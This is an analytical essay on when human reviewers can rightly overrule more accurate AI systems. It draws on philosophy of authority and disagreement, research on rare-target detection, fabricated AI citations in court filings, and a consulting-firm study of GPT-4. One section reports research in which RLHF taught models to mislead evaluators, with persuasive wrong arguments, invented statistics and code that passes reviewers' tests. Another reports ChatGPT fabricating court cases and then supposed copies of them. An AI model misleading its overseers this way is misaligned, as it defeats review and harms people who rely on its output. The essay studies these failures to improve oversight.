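Developers' descriptions of their agents can be hard to reconcile with outside tests. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra handles the most demanding professional work with "unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment". In *DAYJOB*, a test by Surge AI, which sells training data, agents attempted 50 professional tax assignments involving 1,789 files, and an attempt passed if it met 95 per cent of the marking scheme. GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8 per cent of its attempts, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8 per cent. These figures do not measure how often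 agents made gross errors, because an agent could also fail by overlooking a deduction that many accountants would miss.

Long tasks can also hide a gross error from the reviewer. The mistake is visible in the answer when a chatbot tells someone to walk to the car wash, but if an agent enters a client's income in the wrong currency at step 12 of 500, the finished tax return may look normal. Anyone watching step 12 would have seen the mistake immediately, but a reviewer who receives only the return would have to redo the work to find it.

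## When a less accurate judge may overrule a more accurate one

The third premise of the argument is that a person who is less accurate overall can be justified in overruling the system on gross, non-humanlike errors. Philosophers have long discussed the general problem, with examples involving governments, doctors and dinner companions. In an influential account, *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz held, roughly, that someone has authority over you if you would do better, by your own reasons, to follow their directives than to work things out yourself. His *pre-emption thesis* adds that an authority's directive replaces the reasons the authority was supposed to take into account, so you should not weigh the directive alongside them.

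For example, two people may ask an arbitrator to weigh the reasons on both sides of a dispute and settle it. If one of them then goes over the same reasons again and acts on her own conclusion, there was no point in having an arbitrator. Raz also argued that if an authority is right more often than you are, and you follow it except when you feel strongly that it is wrong, you can expect to do worse than if you had always followed it. Full review by a less accurate person has the same problem.

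Even good authorities make mistakes. Raz distinguished *great* mistakes, which are far from the right answer, from *clear* ones, which are easy to see. His example is adding up about thirty numbers. If exactly one of them has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, the total must be wrong. Anyone can see this at a glance, even though the total may be off by less than one. A total that is off by several thousand can look normal, and the only way to find the mistake is to redo the addition.

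Raz took no position on whether people may ignore a clearly mistaken directive. But he pointed out that authority could still function with such an exception, because people can spot a clear mistake without redoing the reasoning. It could not function with an exception for great mistakes, since people would have to redo all the reasoning to know whether the exception applied. A sanity check looks for clear mistakes, so it can miss even the largest errors if they are not clear.

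Raz was mainly concerned with action. In *The Problem of Authority*, he later wrote that he was asking what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. A reviewer, however, has to decide what to believe about an answer, a question that philosophers who write about disagreement have studied more directly.

### Two disagreements about a bill

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines that you and four friends agree to add a 20 per cent tip to a restaurant bill and split it evenly. You work out in your head that each person owes $43, and one of your friends gets $45. You have done this many times together, and when you disagreed, each of you was right equally often. Neither of you is tired or has had more wine than the other. Christensen thinks you should now consider $43 and $45 about equally likely. You can't argue that your friend must be wrong because the answer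 is $43, since that relies on the calculation in dispute.

If your friend were better at arithmetic than you, you should lean towards their answer of $45. A person who does a full review and disagrees with the system is in the same position, because the system is better at the same kind of work.

In the extreme version of the case, your friend says that each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill. Christensen thinks you can dismiss this answer and barely change your mind. Being very sure that the share is not $450 isn't enough to justify this, as his lottery example shows. Your friend has one of a million tickets in a lottery. Her ticket shows three six-digit numbers, and their sum is her entry. You add them up in your head and find that the result doesn't match the winning number in the newspaper, so you are more than 99.9999 per cent sure that she lost. Then she adds up the numbers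 herself and says that she won. If she isn't joking, you should become much less confident, because you could have made the adding mistake as easily as she could.

So high confidence is not enough. In the lottery case, the two of you disagree because of your mental arithmetic. In the extreme restaurant case, you have a separate reason to reject $450, since one person's share can't be larger than the total. Pupils learn this kind of common-sense check to catch their own mistakes. It goes wrong much less often than mental arithmetic, and your friend has probably not used it. You would have rejected $450 if you had got it yourself, so you are not favouring your own work.

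A reliable method gives you no advantage if the other person used it as well. Christensen imagines two people who judge at a glance whether an eight-digit number is prime and are almost always right. If they disagree about a number, neither can dismiss the other, however obvious the answer seems.

A reviewer may not be able to tell from an AI system's written reasoning whether the system has already made the common-sense check that the reviewer relies on. In one of the car wash answers, the check appeared in the text but did not change the advice.

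### How much the impression of absurdity is worth

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, explains the extreme case in terms of probability. When you learn that somebody disagrees with you, your confidence that you are right should equal the probability you would give, setting aside your reasoning about the disputed question, to being right in a disagreement like this one. How absurd you find the other answer is part of what the disagreement is like. In Elga's version of the restaurant case, the answers are $28 and $280. Before doing the sum, you would expect to be right in half of your disagreements with this friend, but in far more than half of those where her answer seems insane.

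The rule also works when one judge is better than the other. Suppose a reviewer disagreed with a more accurate system in 100 past cases and was right in 20 of them. The system's answer looked absurd in 10 of the 100 cases, and the reviewer was right in nine of those 10. The reviewer should then trust the system when its answer is merely different and reject it when it looks absurd.

These figures have to come from cases where somebody has established the right answer independently. Elga shows why with two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never learn the results. If you were entitled to be 70 per cent confident in your own judgement whenever you disagreed, you would eventually become almost certain that you were the better judge, just by comparing your answers with your friend's. That is absurd, since you would have learned nothing about who won. Similarly, a reviewer who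 counts every absurd-looking output as a system error has no evidence of being good at spotting errors.

Elga also considers the case where your friend finds your answer just as insane as you find hers. If each of you has been right in about half of such disagreements, you should regard both answers as equally likely. So when a chatbot stands by its answer after a challenge, that should count in the answer's favor only if the chatbot has usually been right when it did so before.

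Jennifer Lackey gave a different explanation in a 2010 paper on disagreement. You know more about your own condition than about your friend's, including that you are sober and sincere and that you read the bill properly. This makes little difference in an ordinary disagreement. But if a colleague denies that 2 + 2 = 4, you are entitled to be very confident in your own belief, and the most likely explanation is that something is wrong with your colleague. Similarly, a program may have received a damaged file or the wrong patient's scan, and the reviewer may know better which case they are both supposed to be judging.

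Elga's account is the most useful for an organisation with human reviewers, because the organisation can measure how often its reviewers are right when they call an output absurd.

### The broken leg

Meehl advised trusting the formula, but he allowed an exception. Suppose an equation gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. We should ignore the equation, because broken legs are so rare that it contains no variable for them.

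The prediction of 90 per cent was not absurd, and may have been exactly right given the information in the equation. The person who overrules it has an extra fact and does not need to be better at reasoning. Elga describes a similar case, where a weather forecaster gives a 5 per cent chance of rain but does not know that you have been seeding the clouds. You should not adopt her figure, but you can still defer to her judgement by adopting the figure she would give if she knew about the seeding.

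This suggests that a reviewer who knows a fact the system lacks should, where possible, enter it and run the system again. That would not help with the car wash question, which already contains everything needed to answer it.

A reviewer also needs different information to catch these errors. Anybody who reads the car wash question and answer can see the problem, but somebody who sees only the professor's score and the equation's inputs can't know about his leg. To catch such errors, an organisation needs a reviewer who knows the case, such as a nurse who has met the patient.

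The exception is easy to abuse. A broken leg is a fact that anyone can verify, and it almost rules out a trip to the cinema. The equation also leaves out that the professor sounded tired on the phone, but that is much weaker evidence. Research on clinical prediction suggests that experts with extra information of this sort usually still do not beat the formula.

### Correct answers that look absurd

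A reviewer can also be wrong about what is absurd. Grundmann (2021) argues in *Preemptive Authority* that some expert judgements that strike laypeople as obviously false are true, and that laypeople should accept them. One of his examples is a rope tied tightly around the equator. If the rope were 12 metres longer, it would be about 1.9 metres from the ground on average, though most people think it would hardly move. A circle's circumference is 2π times its radius, so adding 12 metres to the circumference adds 12/(2π), or about 1.9 metres, to the radius, whatever the size of the Earth.

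The Monty Hall puzzle has a similar effect. A car is behind one of three doors. A contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that doesn't have the car behind it. Switching to the remaining door raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, but Grundmann cites research in which about 85 per cent of people do not switch.

A reviewer who calls an answer absurd should have to give a reason of a kind that is very rarely wrong, such as "a share can't exceed the total." Most people's intuitions about conditional probability don't meet this standard. Requiring just any reason would not be enough, because even people who refuse to switch doors in the Monty Hall problem have one. They think the chances must be equal because two doors are left.

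In March 2016, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that professional commentators at first suspected a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. The commentators were relying on long experience of which positions turn out well, and AlphaGo was better at that kind of judgement. A reviewer who replaced the move on these grounds would have been doing a full review. In the positions that Tseng and colleagues studied, an amateur who finds the defence has better grounds for overruling the program, because the amateur can play out the moves and see which stones survive.

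Prejudice is a harder problem because whether a judgement is outrageous depends on the person. Grundmann calls a judgement outrageous when a person has a strong impression that it is false. If a reviewer believes that women make poor engineers and a hiring program ranks a woman first for an engineering job, the ranking may seem as absurd to this reviewer as a $450 share of a modest bill. Grundmann also cites psychological research suggesting that incompetent people tend not to notice their incompetence, which would make them more likely to find competent opinions absurd.

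Elga's rule is little help if reviewers estimate their own reliability, because a prejudiced reviewer will overestimate it. In Elga's example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion. Ann thinks Beth is also wrong about many related questions, such as whether people have souls, so she does not regard Beth as equally likely to be right. Elga uses this to explain why we need not suspend judgement on every controversial issue. But a reviewer with many connected prejudices could dismiss the hiring program's rankings in the same way.

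An organisation can reduce this risk by letting reviewers reject an output only on grounds that others can verify, such as an impossible quantity, a contradiction or a missing requirement, and not on an impression such as "she doesn't seem like an engineer". It can also have someone else check a sample of their rejections.

### Whether absurdity should count at all

These cases support the strict view that people should accept even an absurd-looking answer if its source is reliable enough. Grundmann defends a qualified form of this view. An expert in a field reasons better than a layperson and has normally already considered all the evidence the layperson has. If the layperson adjusts the expert's conclusion to reflect her own assessment of that evidence, she moves at least slightly away from a conclusion she herself regards as better, and so is likely to make her belief less rational.

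According to Grundmann, the expert's judgement leaves the layperson's own reasons with no weight. He compares this to looking at objects that appear red and then learning that they are under a red light. Their red appearance is then no longer evidence of their colour, and looking again or finding the red especially vivid doesn't change that. If the comparison is right, a strong impression that an expert is wrong should not count either.

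In the standard objection, a doctor tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of your life. Linda Zagzebski, who extended Raz's idea from action to belief, replied in 2012 that you can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Grundmann thinks this reply fails because your grounds for no longer trusting the doctor would be your own beliefs about medicine, and if pre-emption is correct, those lost all their weight once the doctor gave a judgement. Lackey concludes from such cases that pre-emption is wrong. She thinks an expert's word is strong evidence to weigh with everything else you know, which sometimes outweighs it.

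In *Epistemic Authority*, Constantin and Grundmann defend a limited version of pre-emption. They argue that a layperson who learns what an authority believes has good reason to think the belief results from a better evaluation of her own evidence, so she should stop relying on that evidence directly. She can still use evidence that the authority lacks, such as a broken leg. Grundmann adds that an expert pre-empts only reasons within the expert's own field. A patient can still reject the 4,000 pills because she would have heard of such prescriptions if other doctors gave them. She can also use logic and what she knows from other fields, such as the fact that a share of a bill can't exceed the bill.

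Grundmann also discusses a calculator that displays "2 + 2 = 5". One could respond that the calculator is better than people at complicated sums but not at simple ones, so it has no authority over simple ones. The same could be said of AI systems with a jagged frontier. A model that is better than nearly everyone at olympiad mathematics may be worse than most people at noticing that a car has to be at the car wash. In that case, even the strict view gives no reason to defer to the model on that question. However, it is hard to know in advance which questions people will judge better than the model.

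The strict view still has unattractive consequences, which Grundmann accepts. If you lived in an isolated community with only one doctor and no outside medical information, it could be rational to follow the doctor's advice to take 4,000 pills an hour. Lackey has a similar example of a trusted pastor who teaches that women are morally inferior to men. Grundmann concludes that people in an isolated community with no access to other moral authorities should believe the pastor. Many readers will take this as a reason to reject the view. In *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking* (2026), Grundmann still defends pre-emption, though he does not want to exempt experts from rational scrutiny by laypeople.

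Deference can also be partial. *Second-Order Reasons* (1989) argues against Raz that people in institutions often rely on reasons about how to treat other reasons without excluding the underlying considerations. In a sanity check, the reviewer likewise accepts the system's answer by default but still watches for clear mistakes.

### Rejecting an answer and replacing it

In a full review, the reviewer does the same kind of work as the system. If the system is better at this work, a disagreement is evidence that the reviewer made the mistake. In a sanity check, the reviewer relies on a test that is more reliable than either the reviewer's or the system's attempt at the task. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well people apply such tests, so Meehl's findings do not refute the third premise. But the premise does not justify rejecting an output whenever it "looks wrong" to an experienced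 professional, because that impression often comes from the kind of judgement at which the system is better.

A reviewer with good reason to reject an answer may not have good reason to replace it with their own. You can know that the share can't be $450 without knowing that it is $43, and Elga points out that you can be much more confident that your friend is wrong than that you are right. A reviewer can safely supply the answer if the rejection leaves only one option, as it does when the choice is between walking and driving to a car wash. In other cases, the reviewer should have somebody redo the work. If a program reports a broken rib on an X-ray of a hand, a hospital clerk can see that the report is wrong, but a radiologist still has to read the film.

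## Gross and subtle errors: which ones human reviewers catch

The argument's fourth premise is that human reviewers do catch gross errors. A clerk may be entitled to reject a report of a broken rib on a hand X-ray, but must first notice the error. How often reviewers catch gross errors depends mainly on how plausible an error looks and how rare errors are.

### Easy and hard checks

In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) studied both factors with a simple visual task. People looked at pictures of ten shapes on a cloudy background and decided whether one of the shapes was a T with a perfectly centred crossbar. The other shapes had off-centre crossbars and looked a little like an L. A mock AI drew a blue box around the T. The researchers placed the boxes themselves, so they controlled how often the "AI" was wrong and in what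 way.

Sometimes the box surrounded an L in a picture that had no T. A person could catch this false alarm just by looking inside the box. Other pictures had a T but no box, and a person could catch such a miss only by repeating the AI's search through all ten shapes. The false alarms therefore resemble gross errors and the misses resemble subtle ones in how easily a person can catch them, although mistaking an L with an off-centre crossbar for a T is not an absurd error.

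About 200 experienced online workers took part in the experiment that varied the AI's accuracy.

| AI accuracy (%) | False alarms corrected (%) | Misses corrected (%) | People's score with the AI (%) | Score from always agreeing with the AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 94 | 66 | 91 | 80 |
| 80 | 97 | 67 | 93 | 87 |
| 90 | 89 | 52 | 96 | 93 |

The last column is higher than the AI's accuracy because, in a third of its errors, the AI boxed an L in a picture that had a T elsewhere. Anyone who saw the box and answered "yes" was right by luck.

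People corrected far more false alarms than misses at every level of AI accuracy. When the AI missed a target T, they found it less often than a separate group working without AI, who found about 74 per cent of the targets. When the AI was 95 per cent accurate, people scored 97 per cent, about what they would have scored by always agreeing with it.

In three later experiments, Matzen and colleagues used less experienced workers. These workers also corrected more false alarms than misses in every condition with both kinds of error, but they did much worse overall. In one condition with an AI that was 80 per cent accurate, they corrected only 33 per cent of the false alarms. A general warning to look out for the AI's errors raised this to 64 per cent. In one experiment, people who wrongly accepted a false alarm had answered faster than people who caught it, which suggests that errors that are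 easy to check can still get through because reviewers don't check them.

People also find text less believable when its hallucinations are larger. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), 419 survey participants rated genuine answers as the most truthful, answers with a minor hallucination as less truthful, and answers with a major one as the least truthful. A warning about possible inaccuracies helped participants detect hallucinations and did not significantly affect how truthful they found the genuine answers.

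### Reviewers at work

PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians received 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained errors. Epocrates reports that between 13 and 15 of the physicians failed to correct the errors sufficiently, and Medical Economics reports that all but one sent at least one reply with an error.

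In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, physicians did better with a more blatant error. An audit of 50 AI drafts found one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from the draft deleted it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. The audit also found six omissions, but physicians who wrote the same notes by hand left out the same items 58 per cent of the time. One invention and six physicians are too few for a reliable catch rate, but the result fits the pattern in Matzen and colleagues' experiments, where people found it easier to judge what was in the box than to find what was missing.

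Reviewers sometimes catch errors that do not look absurd. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a child welfare hotline whose staff saw a computed risk score for each case. Some of the scores were wrong. A low score does not look absurd, but the staff, like somebody who knows about the professor's broken leg, had other information about the case, and they still chose to investigate many cases with mistakenly low scores. Because the study examined real work rather than a laboratory task, it is some of the better evidence for the fourth premise. It supports review by people who know the case more than review by people who see only the output.

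### Training that makes errors convincing

A language model's training partly determines how plausible its errors look. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers reward a model for answers that people approve of. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Having people judge every training answer would have cost too much, so they used automatic scores in place of human approval. They scored programs on whether they passed the two simplest tests, because human evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests of their own.

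Human evaluators then judged work the models produced before and after this training. They had three minutes per question to choose between two answers, and could see the passage and the model's argument. They had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it.

| Task | Wrong outputs approved before training (%) | Wrong outputs approved after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on judgements of similar answers | 41.0 | 65.1 |
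| Questions, reward based on general chatbot preferences | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The models hardly improved at the tasks themselves. After the training, the evaluators approved more than half of the wrong answers to the questions, which is worse than chance.

The training had also, in effect, replaced some gross errors with subtle ones. Before it, a model might defend answer A and then conclude that B was right, and its wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterward, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and relied on selective quotations or convincing made-up statistics. Its wrong programs were harder to read and could pass all three to five tests an evaluator wrote.

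The experiment is old for this field, and its conditions were hard on the evaluators. The passages would take about 15 minutes to read properly. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead of approval, the models got better at the tasks and misled people far less often. Reasoning training also rewards correct answers, so it may not make models more misleading in mathematics and code. But computers can't check the answers to many of the questions people ask, and for those, developers have to rely on somebody's judgement of what looks good.

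A later experiment suggests why plausible errors are hard to notice. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) recorded the electrical brain activity of 27 people as they read AI-generated text. Their brains responded differently to hallucinated words only when they correctly recognised the hallucination. The researchers suggest that fluent text that fits its context weakens the brain's detection of conflicts. The recordings cannot prove this, but they are evidence against the idea that a reviewer who misses a plausible error will still feel that something is off.

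### Fabricated citations in court

A made-up court case in a legal brief falls between gross and subtle errors. It looks like any other citation, but a reviewer who searches a legal database for it can find out within a minute or so that it does not exist, without redoing any of the legal reasoning.

In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a list of court decisions about material invented by AI. One of the earliest is Mata v. Avianca, in which a law firm's filing cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court and the other side questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written.

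Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the list at about 712 decisions in late December 2025, some 90 per cent of them from that year. By 10 October 2026 it had roughly tripled to 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill, a software vendor. The list grew this much even though courts had been punishing lawyers for citing fake cases since 2023.

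Nobody knows how many fake citations lawyers removed before filing or how many the courts missed, so these counts don't give a failure rate. Some of the filings also had no reviewer. In Garner v. Kadince, a Utah case that Charlotin lists, an unlicensed law clerk had used ChatGPT, and neither lawyer reviewed the petition before filing it.

Another case shows how a partial review can fail. According to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge then found seven more quotations that were missing from the original decisions or misrepresented them. The clerk's discovery was good evidence that the other quotations needed checking, but the lawyer only tried to fix the ones already found.

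Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, notes that the list also includes false quotations from real cases, misrepresentations of real cases, and cases that later rulings have overturned. These errors take more work to catch. A reviewer has to open the decision to find a false quotation, and has to read and understand it to recognise a misrepresentation, which is close to a full review.

People still need to check the output of specialised tools. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 per cent in legal research systems that retrieve documents before they answer. It also mentions a change to court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. This is a sensible sanity check because the reviewer has to look up every citation, including the ones that seem fine.

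### Why people miss rare things

Airport screeners and radiologists look for things that are nearly always absent. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed that rarity itself makes people miss a larger share of targets. Psychologists now call this the *prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in an artificial baggage-screening task, the miss rate was four times as high when 1 per cent of the displays contained a target as when half of them did.

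The effect is stronger for even rarer targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes players of a screening game who spotted 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

Experts also miss things more often when they are rare. In North America, only three or four in every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer have it, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, clinicians missed cancers when 1 per cent of the cases had one but found the same cancers when half of the cases did.

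*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) describes two changes in behaviour that could produce the low-prevalence effect. People want stronger evidence before they report a target, so they make fewer false alarms but miss more targets. They also give up searching sooner. A reviewer of AI outputs who behaved like this would dismiss an odd sentence as their own misreading, and would skim the next output because the last 500 were fine. Cox contrasts the effect with *prevalence-induced concept change*, in which people widen a category as its clear members become rare. A reviewer who did that would start to call merely unusual outputs absurd and would wrongly override more of them.

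Sanity checks are also harder because the reviewer has no picture of what to look for. In *How did I miss that?*, participants searched for particular objects and for anything in a broad category. When the category targets were rarer than the particular objects, participants missed 37.5 per cent of the category targets but only 5 per cent of the particular objects. This is another reason to give reviewers a short list of specific grounds for rejection instead of telling them to flag anything absurd.

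Willpower does little to counter the low-prevalence effect, according to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, and most other remedies have disappointed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes tests of seven remedies, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also caused more false alarms. Adding reviewers may help less than expected, because people who work under the same conditions tend to miss the same things, as *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out.

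Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested computer aids that highlight possible cancers. People who searched each image before seeing the computer's marks missed fewer targets than people who saw the marks from the start, with no increase in false alarms. But this method requires a full search of every image, so it loses the speed that makes a sanity check attractive.

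### Better systems and less reliable checks

Because of the prevalence effect, a reviewer may catch a smaller share of gross errors as the system improves and makes fewer of them. Suppose a system makes 100 gross errors in 10,000 outputs and a reviewer catches 80 per cent of them, so 20 get through. The developer then cuts the gross errors to ten. If the reviewer now catches only 40 per cent, six get through. Users are still better off, but the reviewer reads the same 10,000 outputs to catch four errors instead of 80. A company that still assumed a catch rate of 80 per cent would expect only two to get through.

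The direct evidence for such a decline with AI aids is mixed. In Matzen and colleagues' experiment with experienced workers, people corrected significantly fewer false alarms when the AI was 95 per cent accurate than when it was 50 per cent accurate. Their later experiments did not consistently repeat this result, and in some conditions people caught more false alarms with a more accurate AI. The most accurate AI in these experiments was still wrong on one picture in 20, so no experiment tested errors as rare as one in 1,000. The case for a decline at that level rests on visual search, and people may behave differently when they read text.

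A reviewer may also check less because, when errors are rare, checking everything can take more time than it saves. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) set up a task in which looking up one line of a financial statement takes three minutes and an error that gets through wastes ten hours. Checking all nine lines takes 27 minutes, so it saves time only if more than 27/600, or 4.5 per cent, of the drafts contain an error. The reviewer was an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. It caught every error with nine lookups, but only 48 per cent with three. When told the true error rate, it made fewer lookups as errors became rarer.

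By the same arithmetic, checks for gross errors are easier to justify. If a glance takes ten seconds and always reveals the error, it is worthwhile as long as at least one output in 3,600 contains one. The prevalence effect is a reason to doubt that reviewers would always catch errors that rare.

### What an absurd error does to trust

A reviewer who has seen the system make an absurd mistake may trust its other outputs less. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson tested this in 2006 with an automated aid that helped people detect targets. The aid failed on easy trials for some people and only on difficult trials for others. Those who had seen it fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, and they performed worse overall. It made little difference whether the aid had missed a target or raised a false alarm.

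This reaction is often sensible towards a person but much less so towards a system with a jagged frontier. A reviewer who reacts this way will wrongly override the system on hard cases, where its help is worth most.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that an aid's failures affected people's trust and complacency more than its correct recommendations did. One benefit is that visible errors can keep reviewers alert. In one of Matzen and colleagues' experiments, the AI was always 90 per cent accurate, but the proportions of easy and hard errors varied. People corrected 89 per cent of false alarms when these made up two thirds of the AI's errors, but only 50 per cent when they made up one third. People also corrected more of the misses when false alarms were more common (44 against 26 per cent), though that difference was not statistically significant. A developer who removes the most visible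 errors first may therefore make reviewers less likely to notice the remaining ones.

Madhavan and colleagues recommended telling people specifically what an automated aid is bad at. A reviewer who knows that a model often overlooks unstated requirements has a reason to check for those, but not to distrust its arithmetic.

### Whether the errors that reviewers catch matter

If reviewers mostly catch obvious errors, those may be the errors that do the least harm. If an AI system tells a car owner to walk to the car wash, most people would notice the mistake before leaving home, and anyone who followed the advice would discover it on arrival. A plausible error in a contract could get past both the reviewer and the client and cost a great deal of money years later. A sanity check would then mainly save users from errors they would have noticed themselves. This is a serious objection wherever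 somebody reads the output before acting on it.

But an error that is easy to see can also do great harm, since clear mistakes in Raz's sense may also be great ones. If a program loses a decimal point and turns 5.0 units of insulin into 50, the patient could die. A nurse who knows the usual dose can see the mistake without recalculating the prescription, but the patient may not know enough to notice it. If the program sends the dose straight to a pump, nobody else will have a chance to catch the error.

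Some evidence suggests that human review removes errors that matter. *For the record*, a review of research on automatic medical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. Speech recognition may be an easy case, because a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence. The physicians who reviewed drafted replies to patients did much worse, and some of the errors they let through could have seriously harmed a patient.

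A tenfold overdose also looks like a gross error only to someone who knows the normal range. If a drug's doses vary widely between patients, even a pharmacist might have to look up the patient's weight and kidney function to recognize the error. A hospital that assigned the sanity check to an administrator would save money but miss most of the errors the check is meant to catch.

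## Professionals working just outside an AI assistant's competence

Many professionals use a language model as an assistant and decide as they work when to believe it. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) tested this way of working in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, the study that gave the jagged frontier its name. They studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm. Some had OpenAI's GPT-4 for work that the model could do well, and others had it for a task designed to be beyond its abilities. The study circulated as a working paper from September 2023 and appeared in *Organization Science* in March 2026.

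All the consultants first did a similar task without AI, as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to write good prompts. The consultants had reason to try hard because honest effort counted towards their annual bonus, unless they finished in the bottom 5 per cent, and the firm told supervisors which consultants finished in the top 20 per cent.

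### Work that GPT-4 could do

About half the consultants (385) had to invent a shoe for a neglected market. The task had 18 parts, such as proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. Business students graded the answers from 1 to 10 on qualities such as creativity and analysis.

The consultants without AI averaged 4.4. Those with GPT-4 scored 29.9 per cent higher, and those who also had the overview scored 33.9 per cent higher. (Somers's *How generative AI can boost highly skilled workers' productivity* reports gains of 38 and 42.5 per cent, which come from an earlier version of the paper.) Consultants with GPT-4 also finished more of the parts, 91 to 93 per cent compared with 82 per cent without it, and worked about a quarter faster. Those who had done worse on the baseline task gained the most.

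Because such grades are subjective, the researchers also had students with experience in footwear design grade the work. Their grades showed slightly larger gains over the whole job. But when designers rated individual shoe ideas for creativity alone, those from consultants with GPT-4 scored only 12 to 14 per cent higher.

### A case built to mislead it

The other 373 consultants advised a fictional company with three brands. Each wrote a memo of 500 to 750 words telling the chief executive which brand to invest in and how to improve it. They had a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with people inside the company.

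The researchers and BCG adapted the case from the kind the firm uses in job interviews. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews supplied with it contained details that changed how the figures should be read. A consultant who used both could find the right brand, but GPT-4 would tend to recommend the wrong one if someone simply pasted in the instructions, the data and the interviews. The researchers tested and revised the case several times to make sure of this.

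| | Consultants | Right brand (%) | Average time (minutes) | Rating of the memo (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 129 | 84.5 | 38 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 119 | 70.6 | 31 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and prompting overview | 125 | 60.0 | 26 | 7.3 |

Across the two GPT-4 groups, 34.8 per cent of people chose a wrong brand, compared with 15.5 per cent of those without AI. The prompting overview seems to have increased errors further, though the difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Perhaps learning to write better prompts encouraged people to hand over more of the analysis.

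We can estimate roughly how many consultants GPT-4 misled. Suppose it always recommended a wrong brand, and each consultant either adopted its recommendation or ignored it. Suppose also that those who ignored it were right as often as the consultants without AI. If a share *f* adopted it, then

share correct = 0.845 × (1 − *f*).

This makes *f* about 16 per cent for the group with GPT-4 alone and 29 per cent for the group with the overview. On these assumptions, most consultants resisted the wrong advice. But some may never have asked GPT-4 which brand to choose, so the share misled among those who did ask could be higher.

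The memos written with GPT-4 were also more convincing, even when they were wrong. BCG consultants who had not taken part, and business students, rated each memo for coherence and persuasiveness without knowing which brand was right. Among memos written without AI, wrong ones averaged 5.3 and correct ones 6.0. Wrong memos written with GPT-4 scored about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than wrong memos written without AI, or roughly 7, after adjustment for differences between the consultants. A manager who judged the memos by coherence and persuasiveness would therefore have tended to prefer a wrong memo written with GPT-4 to a correct one written without it. The estimate is imprecise because only 20 consultants without AI chose the wrong brand.

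### What the brand case says about human review

GPT-4's error was subtle, because recommending one clothing brand over another is not absurd and readers could find the mistake only by working through the interviews and the figures together. A sanity check would probably have let the wrong memos through. The result is therefore more evidence that people miss plausible errors, but it is not evidence against the claim that they catch gross ones.

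The consultants were also better than GPT-4 at this task, which is reason enough to let them overrule it, but many did not. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, the lead author, told Somers that people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends". An organisation can therefore end up with the AI's less accurate answer even when its staff are better at the task.

The consultants who did the whole analysis themselves were right most often, which could be an argument for full review. On the shoe project, however, full review would have given up most of what GPT-4 contributed. A firm would need to know beforehand which kind of task it had, and the experiment suggests that BCG's own consultants often could not tell. BCG's designers had meant the two sets of tasks to be about equally complex.

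Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose the brand case because GPT-4 failed on it, so the 19 points don't estimate how much harm the model did in ordinary consulting. They acknowledge relying on a single task as a limitation. If one consulting task in 200 were like the brand case, the average loss would be small, but the experiment doesn't show whether the true figure is one in 200 or one in five.

It is also hard to say whether a reviewer would have done better than these consultants, who wrote the memo themselves and could question GPT-4 as they worked. A reviewer who received only the finished memo would have had less information, but one who had worked out an answer before reading it might have done as well as the consultants who worked without AI.

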